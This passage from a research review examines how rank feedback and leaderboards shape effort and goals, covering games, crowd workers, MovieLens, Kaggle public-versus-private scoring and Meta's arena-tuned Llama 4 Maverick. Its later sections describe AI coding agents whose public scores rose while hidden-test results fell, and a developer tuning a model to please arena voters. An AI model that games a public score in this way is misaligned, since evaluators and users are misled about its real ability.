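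Players who saw a similar player's score had an average best score of 16.5, compared with 11.2 for those who saw the leader's. A third group saw the leader's score on a distorted chart that made their own score look closer, and averaged 15.2. Colusso and colleagues found that showing a similar player's score and distorting the chart each helped only experienced players, who made up 340 of the 425 players.

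The evidence that the label helped overall is reasonably good. The 95% confidence interval for the gain, calculated from the averages and standard deviations, runs from about 1 to 10 points. It is much less certain that the label helped only experienced players. Colusso and colleagues used Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of the scores is about equal to their mean. The mean was 14.4 and the variance about 390, so the method greatly overstates the precision of the results. A rough correction would make the standard errors four or five times as large, and the difference between experienced and inexperienced players would no longer be significant. The three groups included only 85 inexperienced players in total, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on them.

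Colusso and colleagues also asked players what they had been trying to do, which is the most direct evidence about players' aims in any of these experiments. Just over half of the experienced players described competitive goals, such as beating the target. Most of the inexperienced players wanted to see what the game was about or learn how it worked. The two groups played a similar number of rounds, so the number of rounds would not have revealed this difference. But the comparison is between kinds of player, and players gave their answers after the game. Colusso and colleagues did not report whether the label changed players' goals, and every player saw a target of some kind.

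The five highest-scoring experienced players stopped once they had beaten the target. Each played fewer than three rounds, compared with an average of nine, and said there was nothing left to accomplish. A target can therefore lead players to score highly but also to stop early.

### Short sessions among strangers

The main doubt about Quantum Moves is that players who saw different boards had also arrived at different times. Lovász and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning players at random, so everyone had an equal chance of seeing the board whenever they arrived. The extra games in their study are therefore good evidence that a board can prolong play. However, they counted games within a single visit, whereas the Quantum Moves study counted people who came back later. A board could easily keep someone playing for another two minutes without bringing them back the next day.

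The Oxford experiment lasted about 90 minutes, and the students had no internet access and nothing else to do. Someone who came 10th could slow down but had little reason to leave. On a website, someone equally disappointed might quit, and the boost from coming last might not last through a month at the bottom. The students also had no colleagues, customers or old rivals watching. Gill and colleagues leave open whether people respond the same way when their organisation is ranked, as happens to a developer's staff.

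In the word grid, the shape game and Flappy Bird, players could score only by doing what the task asked, so those who cared only about rank would have behaved much like those who wanted to do the task well. A longer experiment would therefore not necessarily reveal more about which goal players had.

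## Field experiments on people who rate and label

Unlike the players in those games, a rater can give a film four stars without watching it, or call a photograph sharp without looking at it, and the answer still counts. Rank feedback could therefore lead raters to enter more judgements, more careful ones, or more of whatever earns points, and a count of judgements would not show which. Researchers have tested rank feedback on film raters and on workers paid to judge images, whose task resembles an arena voter's. They ran these tests on live websites that people could leave whenever they liked.

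### Paid workers who learned their rank

For *Rankings and Social Tournaments*, Barankay (2011) hired people on Mechanical Turk to examine photographs of walls and pavements around the University of Pennsylvania. Workers reported whether each picture was in focus, whether it showed any cracks or lines, how long the lines were compared with the picture's width, and how good the picture was overall. They earned five cents per picture regardless of the quality of their answers.

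Barankay then emailed 284 workers to invite them to do more of the same work. A random half received a plain invitation. The other half were also told their rank for accuracy on each of the four questions. The last row of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| | No rank in the email | Rank in the email |
|---|---|---|
| Workers invited | 142 | 142 |
| Returned | 88 (62%) | 59 (42%) |
| Pictures per returning worker | 19.6 | 15.3 |
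| Pictures per invited worker | 12.1 | 6.4 |

Barankay reports that workers who learned their rank were 30% less likely to return, though the exact counts give 33%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in return rates, calculated from those counts, runs from about 9 to 32 percentage points, so the email almost certainly discouraged people from returning. Those who did return completed 22% fewer pictures, but this comparison is less reliable because the email may have driven away a particular kind of worker, leaving two groups that were no longer random. Output per invited worker, which avoids this problem, fell by nearly half.

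Rank did not affect pay, and Barankay had already paid for all the earlier work regardless of its accuracy. Workers with a low rank may still have feared that the employer would reject their next batch. The job description stressed that quality mattered, and although Barankay writes that the email explained that rank would not affect pay, the wording printed in the appendix does not include this.

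Learning their rank seemed to discourage workers less when they had ranked well, but the evidence for this is weak. Among workers who had reached the top ten on at least one question, Barankay found no statistically significant effect of learning their rank on whether they returned (p = 0.43) or how many pictures they completed (p = 0.38). The estimates were still negative, at about 34% lower odds of returning and three fewer pictures. They were too imprecise to show that good news was harmless, or even less harmful than other news.

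Even without rank feedback, the top-ten workers were much less likely to return than other workers, and those who did return completed about 15 fewer pictures. Barankay measured accuracy as the share of correct answers, so someone who stopped after two or three pictures could easily have had a perfect record. Many of the top places may therefore have gone to people who had completed very few pictures.

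Few workers chose to have their rank in the first place. Barankay had originally advertised the job under two titles, one of which promised feedback on rank. The plain version attracted 254 workers and the other only 76, although three quarters of those who later answered a survey said they wanted such feedback. (These figures add up to 330, and Barankay doesn't explain why only 284 people appear in the second stage.)

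*How (not) to Incent Crowd Workers* (Straub, Gimpel and colleagues, 2015) tested the effect of showing Mechanical Turk workers their position during a contest. Each worker had three minutes to move as many on-screen sliders as possible to the midpoint, competing against the recorded result of an earlier worker. The winner earned a one-dollar bonus and the loser earned none. Some workers saw the opponent's score throughout, while others saw it only at the end. Anyone could press a button to quit.

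One study of 331 workers varied the opponent's strength. Workers who saw they faced a weak opponent were no more likely to quit than those without feedback, but they completed about two fewer sliders. Workers who saw they faced a mediocre or strong opponent were more likely to quit. Those who carried on against a strong opponent did about as well as workers without feedback.

In a further study of 394 workers, Straub and colleagues gave some an opponent of similar ability, expecting an even match to bring out the most effort. Seeing this opponent's score instead lowered output by 2.6 sliders on average (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 4.9), partly because more people quit. Workers in another of the studies averaged about 28 sliders in two minutes, which suggests about 41 in three minutes and a loss of roughly 6%.

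In the Flappy Bird experiment, a target from a similar player raised scores. That target did not change between rounds, whereas the slider workers saw their opponent's total rise as they worked, which may have distracted them. They also had good reason to give up when they fell behind, since second place paid nothing and the site offered other work.

### A comparison with the median member

MovieLens is a non-commercial website, run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, that recommends films to its members based on their ratings. Each new rating can improve the recommendations for other members and for the member who enters it. In June 2005, Chen, Harper and colleagues tested whether a comparison with other members would bring in more ratings (*Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities*).

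The researchers randomly assigned 398 volunteers to three groups and sent each group a different newsletter. One group of 134 learned how many films they had rated in total, and whether this was more than, less than or about the same as the median for members who joined around the same time. A control group, also of 134, received a fact about their own ratings with no comparison. The third group received a different kind of score.

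The table shows average ratings per member for the month before the recruitment email and the month after the newsletter. Each row covers about 45 of the members who learned the median. The last column gives the change among control members in the same third of the distribution.

| Position | Before | After | Change | Change in control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 4.2 | 26.4 | +22.2 | −0.3 |
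| Around the median | 3.0 | 11.7 | +8.7 | −9.9 |
| Above the median | 50.0 | 19.0 | −31.0 | −7.5 |

Members below the median had been rating only about one film a week, so their 530% increase added 22 ratings a month. Chen and colleagues found that rating a popular film typically took nine seconds, which puts the extra work at a little over three minutes a month. The increase was still clearly larger than the change in the control group (p = 0.01).

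The 62% fall among members above the median is much less convincing. Heavy raters in the control group also slowed down, and the difference between the two falls was not significant (p = 0.41). Almost all of the fall came from the newest members, about 15 people whose ratings dropped by an average of 108 a month. Among longer-standing members above the median, ratings rose or stayed the same. New members may spend their first few weeks entering films they saw years ago, and then slow down with or without a newsletter.

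The comparison with the median may not explain all the increase at the bottom either. Both newsletters had links for rating films, but the one with the comparison put them under a prompt to rate more, while the control newsletter listed more general things to do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the results. The volunteers were also unusually keen, having rated an average of 495 films each, compared with a site average of 113.

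A single comparison with the median is a milder form of rank feedback than a leaderboard, and members had little hope of changing their position quickly. Among active members, the average distance from the median fell only from 354.5 ratings to 347.9, and the order of members hardly changed. People below the median evidently did not need a realistic chance of overtaking anyone to rate a little more. Those who described themselves as competitive increased their ratings the most.

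### Which peers people see

Leung's (2018) master's thesis, *How do one's peers on a leaderboard affect oneself?*, tested on MovieLens how the choice of people on a leaderboard affects the member who sees it. About 14,000 members first received an email asking them to rate films and add tags (words or short phrases that describe a film). Two weeks later, a second email introduced points and a personalised leaderboard to the roughly 1,700 members who had logged in since the first.

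There were 60 boards of 10 people, 25 of 20 and 12 of 50. Members saw only their own board, on which everyone else appeared under an invented name. Leung assigned members with the same recent activity at random to boards with more or less active peers, and to boards on which the scores were close together or far apart. Two equally active people could therefore find themselves in very different company. In simplified form, the model was:

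contributions after the board = own earlier points + peers' average + peers' spread + board size + combinations of these + everything else

The spread is the standard deviation of the peers' earlier scores. Leung expected a wider spread to discourage people, because it makes each place harder to gain. It discouraged people on small boards but encouraged them on large ones. The effects below are for the four weeks after the board appeared. The percentages are relative to 48.8 points, double the average score for the two weeks before it.

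| Difference in peers' earlier scores | Board of 10 | Board of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average one point higher | +2.4 points (+4.9%) | −6.0 points (−12.3%) |
| Standard deviation one point larger | −1.7 points (−3.5%) | +3.0 points (+6.0%) |

Board size made no detectable difference by itself, but Leung suggests that it changed whom people compared themselves with. A board of 10 fits on one screen, so the leader is always in view, and a wide spread puts the leader out of reach. On a board of 50, people may look at their neighbours instead, and a slightly larger gap gives them a reason to try to catch up. In a follow-up survey, which only about 30% of members answered, 66% of respondents on boards of 10 said they compared themselves with the leader, against 42% on boards of 20 and 22% on boards of 50.

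The size of these effects is hard to believe. Taken literally, they imply that a typical member of a 50-person board would stop contributing if their peers' average rose by about eight points. In practice, a few very active members account for much of the total, so the average and the spread tend to rise together and their effects would partly cancel out. Leung obtained similar results after removing the five most active members. However, everyone on a board had nearly the same peers, so the findings for the largest board size depend on only 12 boards, and Leung describes no adjustment for this.

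Leung also tested the effect of rank itself by breaking ties on the boards at random, as in the Oxford experiment. Members who lost a tie and ended up between 2nd and 10th place contributed 10% more over the next 24 hours than those who won one (p = 0.02). Those who lost and ended up between 11th and 50th contributed 8% less (p = 0.03). In a separate analysis of members' initial ranks, motivation peaked at about 10th place.

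This is almost the reverse of the U-shaped response at Oxford, where effort was lowest around 10th place. Tenth place is last on a board of ten, and coming last also spurred on the Oxford students, which might explain the pattern on boards of that size but not on larger ones. Leung also found no significant effect of losing a tie when dividing members into the top and bottom halves of their boards.

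The setting may matter more. The MovieLens board updated continuously, so a member who had just lost a tie could move ahead by adding one tag, while the Oxford students had to wait for the next round. A discouraged MovieLens member could also close the page.

The tie-break result also has weaknesses. Boards of 10 have no 11th place, so comparing the two ranges of ranks partly compares small boards with large ones. Leung divided the ranks in two ways and only one gave significant results, so the finding is more likely to be due to chance than the p-values suggest. Neither experiment is strong enough to settle how people respond to a middling rank.

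### What earns points

Leung's scoring rules show how a leaderboard can change what people aim for. Members earned one point for each rating or tag, or three if the film was obscure (fewer than 40 ratings). Adding a film to the database also earned three points.

A member can rate a film only once but can give it several tags. Rating a well-known film and adding five tags would earn 6 points, or 18 points if the film were obscure. Earning 18 points only by rating well-known films would take 18 films that the member had seen and not yet rated. Members can also tag films they have not watched, since anyone can look up a film's language or genre. A member who wanted to climb the board would therefore do better to spend more time tagging and less time rating.

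After the board appeared, the number of tags rose and the number of ratings fell slightly. Leung infers that members had switched their attention to tags. Total points would have shown only that members were doing more, so the separate counts provide some of the clearest evidence of a possible change of aim in any experiment with rank feedback. But every member had a board, so there was no group without one for comparison. Members had also had two weeks to respond to the first email, which encouraged them to rate films, and some may have turned to tags because they had run out of films to rate.

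Leung also checked whether members were adding careless tags to gain points. He sampled 300 tags, 20 from each of the ten most active members and ten from each of ten others. Only about a dozen were questionable, and one was obviously wrong. Since the most active members had the most to gain from cheating, this is fairly good evidence that the board did not lead to many careless tags.

Leung's check of the tags is weaker evidence that quality stayed the same, because it did not compare them with earlier ones. It also did not cover ratings, where a made-up score would look like any other opinion. Leung praises the tag "Malayalam" for the Indian film *Spirit*, which was useful because the film's MovieLens page did not mention the language. However, two other film databases did, so the member could have added the tag without seeing the film. A change in what members aim for can still benefit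 a site if its points reward something the site needs.

Total contributions were 22% higher in the two weeks after the second email than in the two weeks after the first. Leung considers this a cautious estimate of the board's effect, because people may tire of repeated emails. But there was no control group, and the second email introduced both the points and the board while also reminding people that the site existed. Any of the three could have caused the increase.

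The earlier MovieLens experiment also suggests that people respond to whatever a comparison measures. Members who learned how their number of ratings compared with the median made slightly fewer corrections to the film database than the control group, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level (one-sided p = 0.09). The newsletter had encouraged members to rate films and correct the database, but compared them only on ratings.

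Chen and colleagues calculated a "net benefit" score for each of the 130 members in the experiment's third group. The score estimated how much a member gained from the site after allowing for their time and effort. Members received a newsletter comparing their score with the average, with an explanation that rating popular films would raise it, while rating rare films or correcting the database would help others. Members with scores near the average increased their monthly ratings of popular films by 12.3, while the control group's fell by 7.1. Members with above-average scores made 94% of the third group's database corrections.

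The first result is good evidence that the newsletter affected what people did, because it comes from a comparison with the control group. The 94% figure, however, comes from comparing members who already differed in how they used the site, and those with high scores may simply have been more willing to help.

### More judgements or better ones

Barankay was in the best position to measure accuracy, because the first three questions about each photograph had right answers. In the first stage, workers answered correctly about 75% of the time on focus, 78% on cracks and 44% on length. Barankay set out to study both the quantity and the quality of the returning workers' answers but reports only how many pictures they completed.

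This leaves two possible explanations for the 22% fall in output. The emails ranked people on accuracy, but their pay depended on quantity. Someone who learned they ranked 120th for accuracy might have lost interest and done fewer pictures, or might have slowed down to look at each one more carefully. Losing interest would be a fall in effort, whereas slowing down would be a change of aim from speed to accuracy, which the employer may have wanted. However, greater care cannot explain why so many people did not return at all.

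The fourth question asked for workers' opinion of the picture's overall quality, which has no objectively right answer, yet they still received an accuracy rank for it. Barankay doesn't explain how this accuracy was measured. One common method is to score raters by how often they agree with others, but this gives them a reason to guess the majority view instead of reporting their own. Ranking arena voters on the quality of their votes would raise the same problem.

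The slider task used by Straub and colleagues involves no judgement, and a slider scores only when it is in the right place. Their results therefore show how feedback affects persistence and speed, but not how it affects the care people take over a decision. Straub's doctoral dissertation, *Incentive Engineering for Collaborative Online Work* (2017), includes these experiments and lists feedback and quality as a subject for future research.

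In a laboratory experiment by Eriksson, Poulsen and Villeval (2009), which Straub and colleagues discuss, feedback on relative performance did not change average effort, but people who were behind made more mistakes when they could see their position continuously. Unlike the slider workers, they almost never dropped out. When people feel unable to leave, discouragement or pressure may lower the quality of their work instead.

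In *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation*, Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues (2017) tested points, levels and a leaderboard separately in an online image-tagging experiment, measuring both the number and the quality of tags. People with a leaderboard produced significantly more tags than the control group, but Mekler and colleagues conclude that these features were "effective only for promoting performance quantity". Their results provide no evidence that a leaderboard makes people tag more carefully or that people sacrificed quality to produce the extra tags.

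One result is more favourable. According to *Measuring the Effect of "Bottom-Up" Gamification*, Feyisetan and colleagues found that game features made paid image labelling cheaper and more accurate. But they used points, badges, levels and leaderboards together, so rank may have contributed little to the improvement. Labelling also differs from rating a film or choosing between two chatbot answers, because other people can usually check whether a label fits the image.

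Accuracy is harder to define for opinions, but researchers can still look for signs of carelessness. They could ask people to rate some of the same films again and compare the scores, or test whether the extra ratings improve the site's predictions of what members will like. Neither MovieLens experiment reported such a test, so it is unclear whether members below the median gave their extra ratings carefully or rushed through them.

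## Contests in which people build models against a public score

Machine-learning contests are closer to a developer's work than games or film ratings are. Entrants build a model, submit its predictions, see a score and decide whether to keep improving the model. Many contests also keep a second score hidden until the end. Comparing the two scores can show whether entrants got better at the task or only at the part the leaderboard measured, so these contests provide evidence about what people aim for as well as how hard they work.

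### Two scores from one test

Kaggle, the most widely used host of such contests, started in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2017. The organiser of a contest supplies training data, which includes the outcomes entrants must learn to predict, and test data, which leaves them out. Entrants submit predictions for all the test data, and Kaggle scores them.

Kaggle divides the test data into a public part and a private part, without telling entrants which items belong to which. A live leaderboard shows scores on the public part, while scores on the private part stay hidden until the contest closes and alone decide who wins. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses a contest on photograph quality in which 3,600 test items counted towards the public score and 8,400 towards the private one. Tailoring predictions to the public items would raise an entrant's position on the leaderboard without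 improving their private score.

### Submitting again or giving up

Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, estimated how Kaggle's leaderboard affects effort. They used data from 57 contests with an average prize of $30,489 and an average of 894 teams. All 57 had a live leaderboard, so the data allowed no direct comparison with contests that lacked one. Lemus and Marshall instead built a mathematical model of entrants' decisions, fitted it to the data and simulated the same contests without a leaderboard.

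Players in the model join at random times. After each submission they see its score and learn the cost of making another, which stands for the time and trouble involved. They then either submit again or quit for good. In simplified form, a player submits again if:

cost of another submission < expected payoff from continuing − expected payoff from stopping now

A leaderboard lets players work out both payoffs from their rivals' current scores. Without one, they know only their own scores and what rivals usually achieve, so someone far behind may carry on when a leaderboard would have shown them it was hopeless. Someone with a good score may also stop too early because they don't know a rival has overtaken them.

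Lemus and Marshall first estimated how often players joined, how long submissions took and what scores stronger and weaker players tended to get. They then looked for the costs that best explained when players stopped. They fitted the model only to the top quarter of teams by score, since the others may not have been trying to win.

In the simulations, a leaderboard raised the number of submissions by an average of 21% and the best score by 1.7%. The 95% confidence interval for submissions, calculated from the reported standard error, runs from about 4% to 47%. That interval reflects only differences between contests and does not allow for errors in the model. The leaderboard lowered the best score in about a fifth of contests.

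Teams also seem to respond to the leaderboard in the raw data. On average, a submission had about a 6% chance of being the team's last, and this chance rose by 2.8 percentage points for each additional standard deviation the team was behind the leader. When someone sharply improved on the best score, total submissions fell by about 2%, but teams that went on to finish in the top ten submitted about 5% more. Part of this difference may arise because teams that keep submitting are more likely to finish in the top ten.

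The 21% figure reflects only effort. In the model, each player draws scores from a fixed distribution, so a leaderboard can change how many times players try but not what they try to achieve.

### Why an earlier draft found the opposite

Lemus and Marshall's 2018 draft of *Dynamic Tournament Design*, which used 55 contests, found that removing the leaderboard would increase the total number of submissions. The later version reverses this finding without explaining why. In both versions, strong players would submit less without a leaderboard, and the contest results would be worse.

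The total probably changed sign because it combines two opposite responses. In the later estimates, removing the leaderboard cuts strong players' submissions by about 21% and raises weaker players' by about 23%, although the increase is not statistically significant. Whether the total rises or falls depends on how many players the model classifies as strong and how often each type submits. A change in how Lemus and Marshall sorted players, or in which teams they included, could easily have changed the sign and is a more likely explanation than the two extra contests.

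The effect on the best score is therefore more reliable than the effect on total effort, although both versions use much the same data and approach.

### Student contests with and without a board

Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment that did not depend on the model. They placed 220 University of Illinois students in 44 five-person Kaggle contests and gave a randomly chosen half of the contests a live leaderboard. Students saw the revenue of 30 restaurants and each restaurant's distance from a motorway, and had to predict the revenue of ten more from distance alone. They had ten days, could submit up to ten times a day and competed for a $50 gift card.

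The contests with a leaderboard received 31.6 more submissions on average. The overall average was 23.6, which implies about 39 submissions with a leaderboard and 8 without. The number of participating students hardly differed, so the increase came from students submitting more often. The best entry's prediction error was also lower, at about 0.16 with a leaderboard and 0.22 without. The differences in submissions and prediction error were both statistically significant.

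The fivefold increase is far larger than the 21% in the simulations, probably because the experiment removed more than the board. In the simulated contests without a board, players could still see their own scores. Students in the experiment's contests without a board received no feedback, not even their own scores. They could not tell whether a new attempt had improved on the last, so they had little reason to submit again. The experiment shows that live scores and ranks together have a large effect, but not how much of that effect comes from rank.

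The live score might also have changed how students worked. The instructions define the score as the error over all ten restaurants. If the board used the same ten, a student could have changed one prediction by a known amount, seen how the score changed and calculated that restaurant's true revenue. Eleven submissions would have revealed all ten revenues without any modelling. The average best error of 0.16 suggests that few students did this, but some could have made smaller adjustments in the same way.

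### When a strong leader discourages everyone

*Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which players always saw their own scores and, in half of the contests, also saw the best score so far. They put in less effort when they could see the best score.

Each contest lasted ten rounds. In every round, a player could pay $1 for a random draw that represented the quality of a new idea. Draws averaged 8, and high ones were rare. The player with the highest draw at the end won $10.

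Suppose two players have reached the last round and can see the leader's score. If the leader has 20, a new draw has only an 8% chance of beating it. That chance is worth 82 cents to the follower, less than the $1 cost, so the follower stops. The leader has even less reason to draw, because another draw would help only if the follower also beat 20. More generally, if v is the prize, c is the cost and F(s) is the chance that a draw falls short of the leader's score s:

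- the follower draws if v × (1 − F(s)) > c
- the leader draws if v × (1 − F(s))² / 2 > c

The leader's condition for drawing again is stricter because a new draw changes the result for the leader only if the follower's draw beats the leader's current score, s, and the leader's new draw beats the follower's. With a $10 prize and a $1 cost per draw, the leader stops at scores above about 6.4, and the follower gives up once the leader's score is above about 18.4. Without a leaderboard, each player does best to keep drawing until their own score passes about 12.2. The table applies these rules to three final rounds.

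| Leader's score | Follower's score | Who draws without a board | Who draws with a board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Both | Follower only |
| 15 | 13 | Neither | Follower only |
| 20 | 5 | Follower only | Neither |

A leader who sees a score of 10 to 5 on the leaderboard can relax, and a follower who sees 20 to 5 has reason to give up. But a follower who sees 15 to 13 has reason to try again, even if they would otherwise have been content with 13. The overall effect depends on how often each situation arises. For ten-round contests, Hudja and colleagues predicted 8.36 draws without a leaderboard and 6.34 with one.

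In one experiment, 96 students at Purdue University each played eight contests of both kinds, with and without a public leaderboard. Pairs made an average of 8.50 draws without a leaderboard and 7.54 with one, a fall of 11%. The winning draw was also significantly better without a leaderboard (p = 0.03). In a second experiment, 172 students played in groups of four for a $30 prize, and the leaderboard reduced draws by 21%, from 18.83 to 14.93.

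With the leaderboard, pairs drew more often than the theory predicted, so people gave up less readily than a perfectly calculating player would. Followers drew more than leaders. Everyone became less willing to draw as the leader's score rose, which is the discouragement the theory describes.

### Short contests and long ones

Contest length probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. With only a few rounds left, a follower has little chance of catching up with a high score. Hudja and colleagues calculate that their prediction reverses if the contest is long enough, and a board then leads to more draws. The Kaggle contests lasted an average of 82 days, and the more competitive teams made about 40 submissions each.

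Lemus and Marshall found that a leaderboard increased submissions most in contests where strong players' scores varied widely. The lead changes more often in such contests, so being behind is less discouraging. This would make a leaderboard more useful for problems that people can approach in many different ways.

They also found that a board helped more when submissions were expensive relative to the prize, because players without information tended to stop too soon. This fits the laboratory results less well. A draw cost 10% of the prize in the two-player experiment, whereas a submission cost an estimated average of at most about 2% of the prize in any of the Kaggle contests, so one might have expected the board to help in the laboratory based on cost alone. The short length of the contests may have outweighed this, or the relationship may not hold at such high costs.

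The laboratory players also differed from Kaggle teams. They all drew from the same distribution, so whoever led was lucky rather than skilful. On Kaggle, some teams are consistently better than others, and a leaderboard can keep a strong team working by showing that another strong team is ahead. The laboratory experiment is the cleaner test of rank feedback, but its players could only buy more draws and could not develop or copy a better idea.

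### Prizes before the end

A leaderboard's effect on effort also depends on what the organiser rewards. In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (2023 manuscript, published 2025), Lemus and Marshall studied prizes that depend on the state of a contest before it ends, such as a prize for whoever leads at the halfway point or for the first person to reach a target score.

Such prizes counter two kinds of discouragement. Late in a contest, the leading score may be too high to beat. Early on, taking the lead may seem pointless because rivals have plenty of time to take it back. Paying an early leader gives people an immediate reason to take the lead, but leaves less money to motivate them later, when the score to beat will also be higher.

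Lemus and Marshall simulated several designs using the ten best teams in each of the same 57 contests. The best design combined a prize for the first team to reach a target with another for the final leader. If the organiser chose the target and prizes to suit each contest, submissions rose by an average of 36.5%, but the best score rose by only 0.047 standard deviations.

An organiser would not usually know the right target in advance. When every contest had the same target and prizes, the gain in submissions from this design fell to 8.5%. Paying the leader at six set times raised submissions by about 30%, even with the same schedule in every contest. Giving the whole prize to the first team to reach a target was the riskiest choice, raising submissions by 31% when the target was well chosen but lowering them by 85% when every contest had the same target.

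Lemus and Marshall then tested two designs on the same restaurant problem, with 405 students in 81 groups of five. Every group had a live leaderboard and a total prize of $100. In a third of the groups, the final leader won the whole prize. In another third, the leader at the end of day 9 won $30 and the leader at the end of day 11 won $70. In the rest, the first student to get the error below 0.15 won $30 and the final leader won $70.

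The target prize reduced the best entry's error by 0.054, about a third of the average, while the prize on day 9 had no detectable effect on it. Neither design significantly changed the number of submissions, but the estimates were very imprecise. For the target prize, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 fewer submissions per group to 27 more, against an average of 39. In both designs, students tended to submit more before the early prize and less towards the end. An organiser can therefore change when people work hardest without changing what the leaderboard shows.

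### Fitting the public score

Entrants can overfit to a public score without meaning to. Suppose someone builds twenty versions of a model, each of which is right 80% of the time. On 3,600 public items, their scores would typically vary by about 0.7 percentage points by chance. If the versions made independent mistakes, the best of the twenty would be expected to score about 81.2% on the public items but around 80% on the private ones. In practice, versions of the same model share most of their mistakes, so the gap would be smaller.

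Every reported score also reveals a little about the test answers. Blum and Hardt proposed limiting this leakage by updating an entrant's public score only when a submission clearly beats their previous best. When they recomputed the photograph contest's rankings under this rule, using all 1,785 submissions, the rankings hardly changed. The leading entries had done slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones, so there was little overfitting to prevent.

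The risk is greater when many people test against a few items. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, and they acknowledged that this could lead to overfitting.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), the largest study of the problem, compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests. Entrants had to sort items into categories, and each contest had at least 1,000 submissions. In almost all the contests, public and private scores rose together. If people had been fitting their models to the board, private scores would have levelled off while public scores kept rising.

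Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at 34 contests scored on simple accuracy. Among the top 10% of submissions, public and private scores sometimes differed by more than expected by chance, but usually by only about one percentage point. Five contests had larger average gaps. Four of these had very small test sets or test data from only a few people, and the fifth used a non-random data split. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test items as a reasonable safeguard.

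This is good evidence that thousands of people can compete for a public score and still make real progress. But they had an incentive to make real progress because the private score decided who won. The result is less reassuring about leaderboards where the public score is final.

Lemus and Marshall report a correlation of 0.99 between public and private scores in their 57 contests. Because that figure covers every submission, including many poor ones, it mostly shows that public scores separate good entries from bad ones and reveals little about the order at the top. The eventual winner was in the public top three in about 79% of contests but in first place in only 51%, and one winner had been 54th. Such shifts can happen without overfitting because, as Roelofs and colleagues point out, small chance differences can move entries a long way in the rankings when many have nearly the same score.

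### More recent contests

The newer evidence is broadly similar on average, though some individual contests had bad failures. Bönisch and Losaria (2025) analysed 15 years of Kaggle activity in *Kaggle Chronicles* and concluded that entrants' models generally performed well on unseen data. *KohakuRAG* (2026) describes a recent contest for systems that answer questions from documents. The top teams on the public leaderboard mostly remained competitive on the private one, though one of the top ten fell 12 places.

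Small gains on a public leaderboard are particularly unreliable. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) examines one contest entry and finds that decisions that made a large difference to the public score also helped on the private data, but those that made a small difference did not. Chance could easily move the score by 0.005 to 0.008, so a public gain of 0.003 had only about a 60% to 70% chance of being a real improvement.

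Following the public score can therefore lead people to discard their best work. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), written by a competitor, describes a model that scored 0.844 on the public data and 0.860 on the private data. Several of the competitor's other submissions had higher public scores, so choosing by public score would have meant rejecting the model that scored best on the private data. A widely shared reference model scored 0.856 on the public data but only 0.832 on the private data.

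A board also becomes less useful when many entries reach the top score, as happened in a contest for AI agents described in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026). One entry that used repeated rounds of review and rewriting lost 18 points on the private test, and another that instructed the model not to make things up lost 26. A more cautious entry, with a fallback for when its main method failed, would have beaten several rivals that had scored 18 points higher in public. The fallback made the system more robust but barely raised its public score.

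These contests show that overfitting can be severe when the public test is small or leaves out something important. They don't show that it has become more common since 2019, because they are single cases and people are more likely to write about a contest in which the rankings changed dramatically.

Overfitting does not require competitive feelings either. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) tested AI systems that repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the version with the best public score. On one problem from AtCoder, a programming contest site, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. Keeping the best-scoring version was enough to produce this gap, so a difference between public and private scores does not prove that entrants cared more about their rank than about the task.

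Asking entrants gives more direct evidence of what they were trying to do. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports on a contest to build AI agents for situations that involve both cooperation and conflict. Teams regularly checked the public board, tried to guess how the leading agents worked and adjusted their own designs. A few gave their agents misleading or obscure names to make them harder to copy. Because the rankings moved around so much, several teams changed their aim to consistent results instead of an occasional very high score. This change may have been for the better, since an agent that performs consistently is often more useful than one that occasionally does very well.

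## How developers have responded to arena rankings

Kaggle picks winners by a score that stays hidden until the contest ends. Arenas have no hidden score, so a developer that tunes a model to please voters can keep the rank it gains. Evidence on whether developers do this comes from which models they enter, how often they test and what they say about it. Much of it dates from spring 2025, when Meta launched a new family of models and researchers published a critical audit of the largest arena.

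### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the first Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. In a launch statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the company's head of generative AI said that "an experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1,417 on the arena. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this score placed it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison later wrote, slightly inaccurately, that it had topped the leaderboard. The downloadable Maverick was a different version.

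Meta had entered the experimental version as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental and said it was optimised for conversation. Within days, Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could see what voters had liked. In the statement Willison quoted, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also promised to tighten its rules and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

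Longer and better formatted answers explain only part of the difference. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, in The Decoder, reported that the experimental version fell from second to fifth under style control, Arena's adjustment for length and formatting. The released version ranked 30 places lower. The two comparisons use different boards, so this is only a rough guide, but Meta seems to have made a change that voters liked and that the adjustment did not capture.

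The released model ranked 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, a profile that combines results from many tests into a single index, so it was not especially weak by other measures. The experimental version has no comparable figure. It may have been worse than the released model at mathematics or coding, or equally good and more pleasant to talk to.

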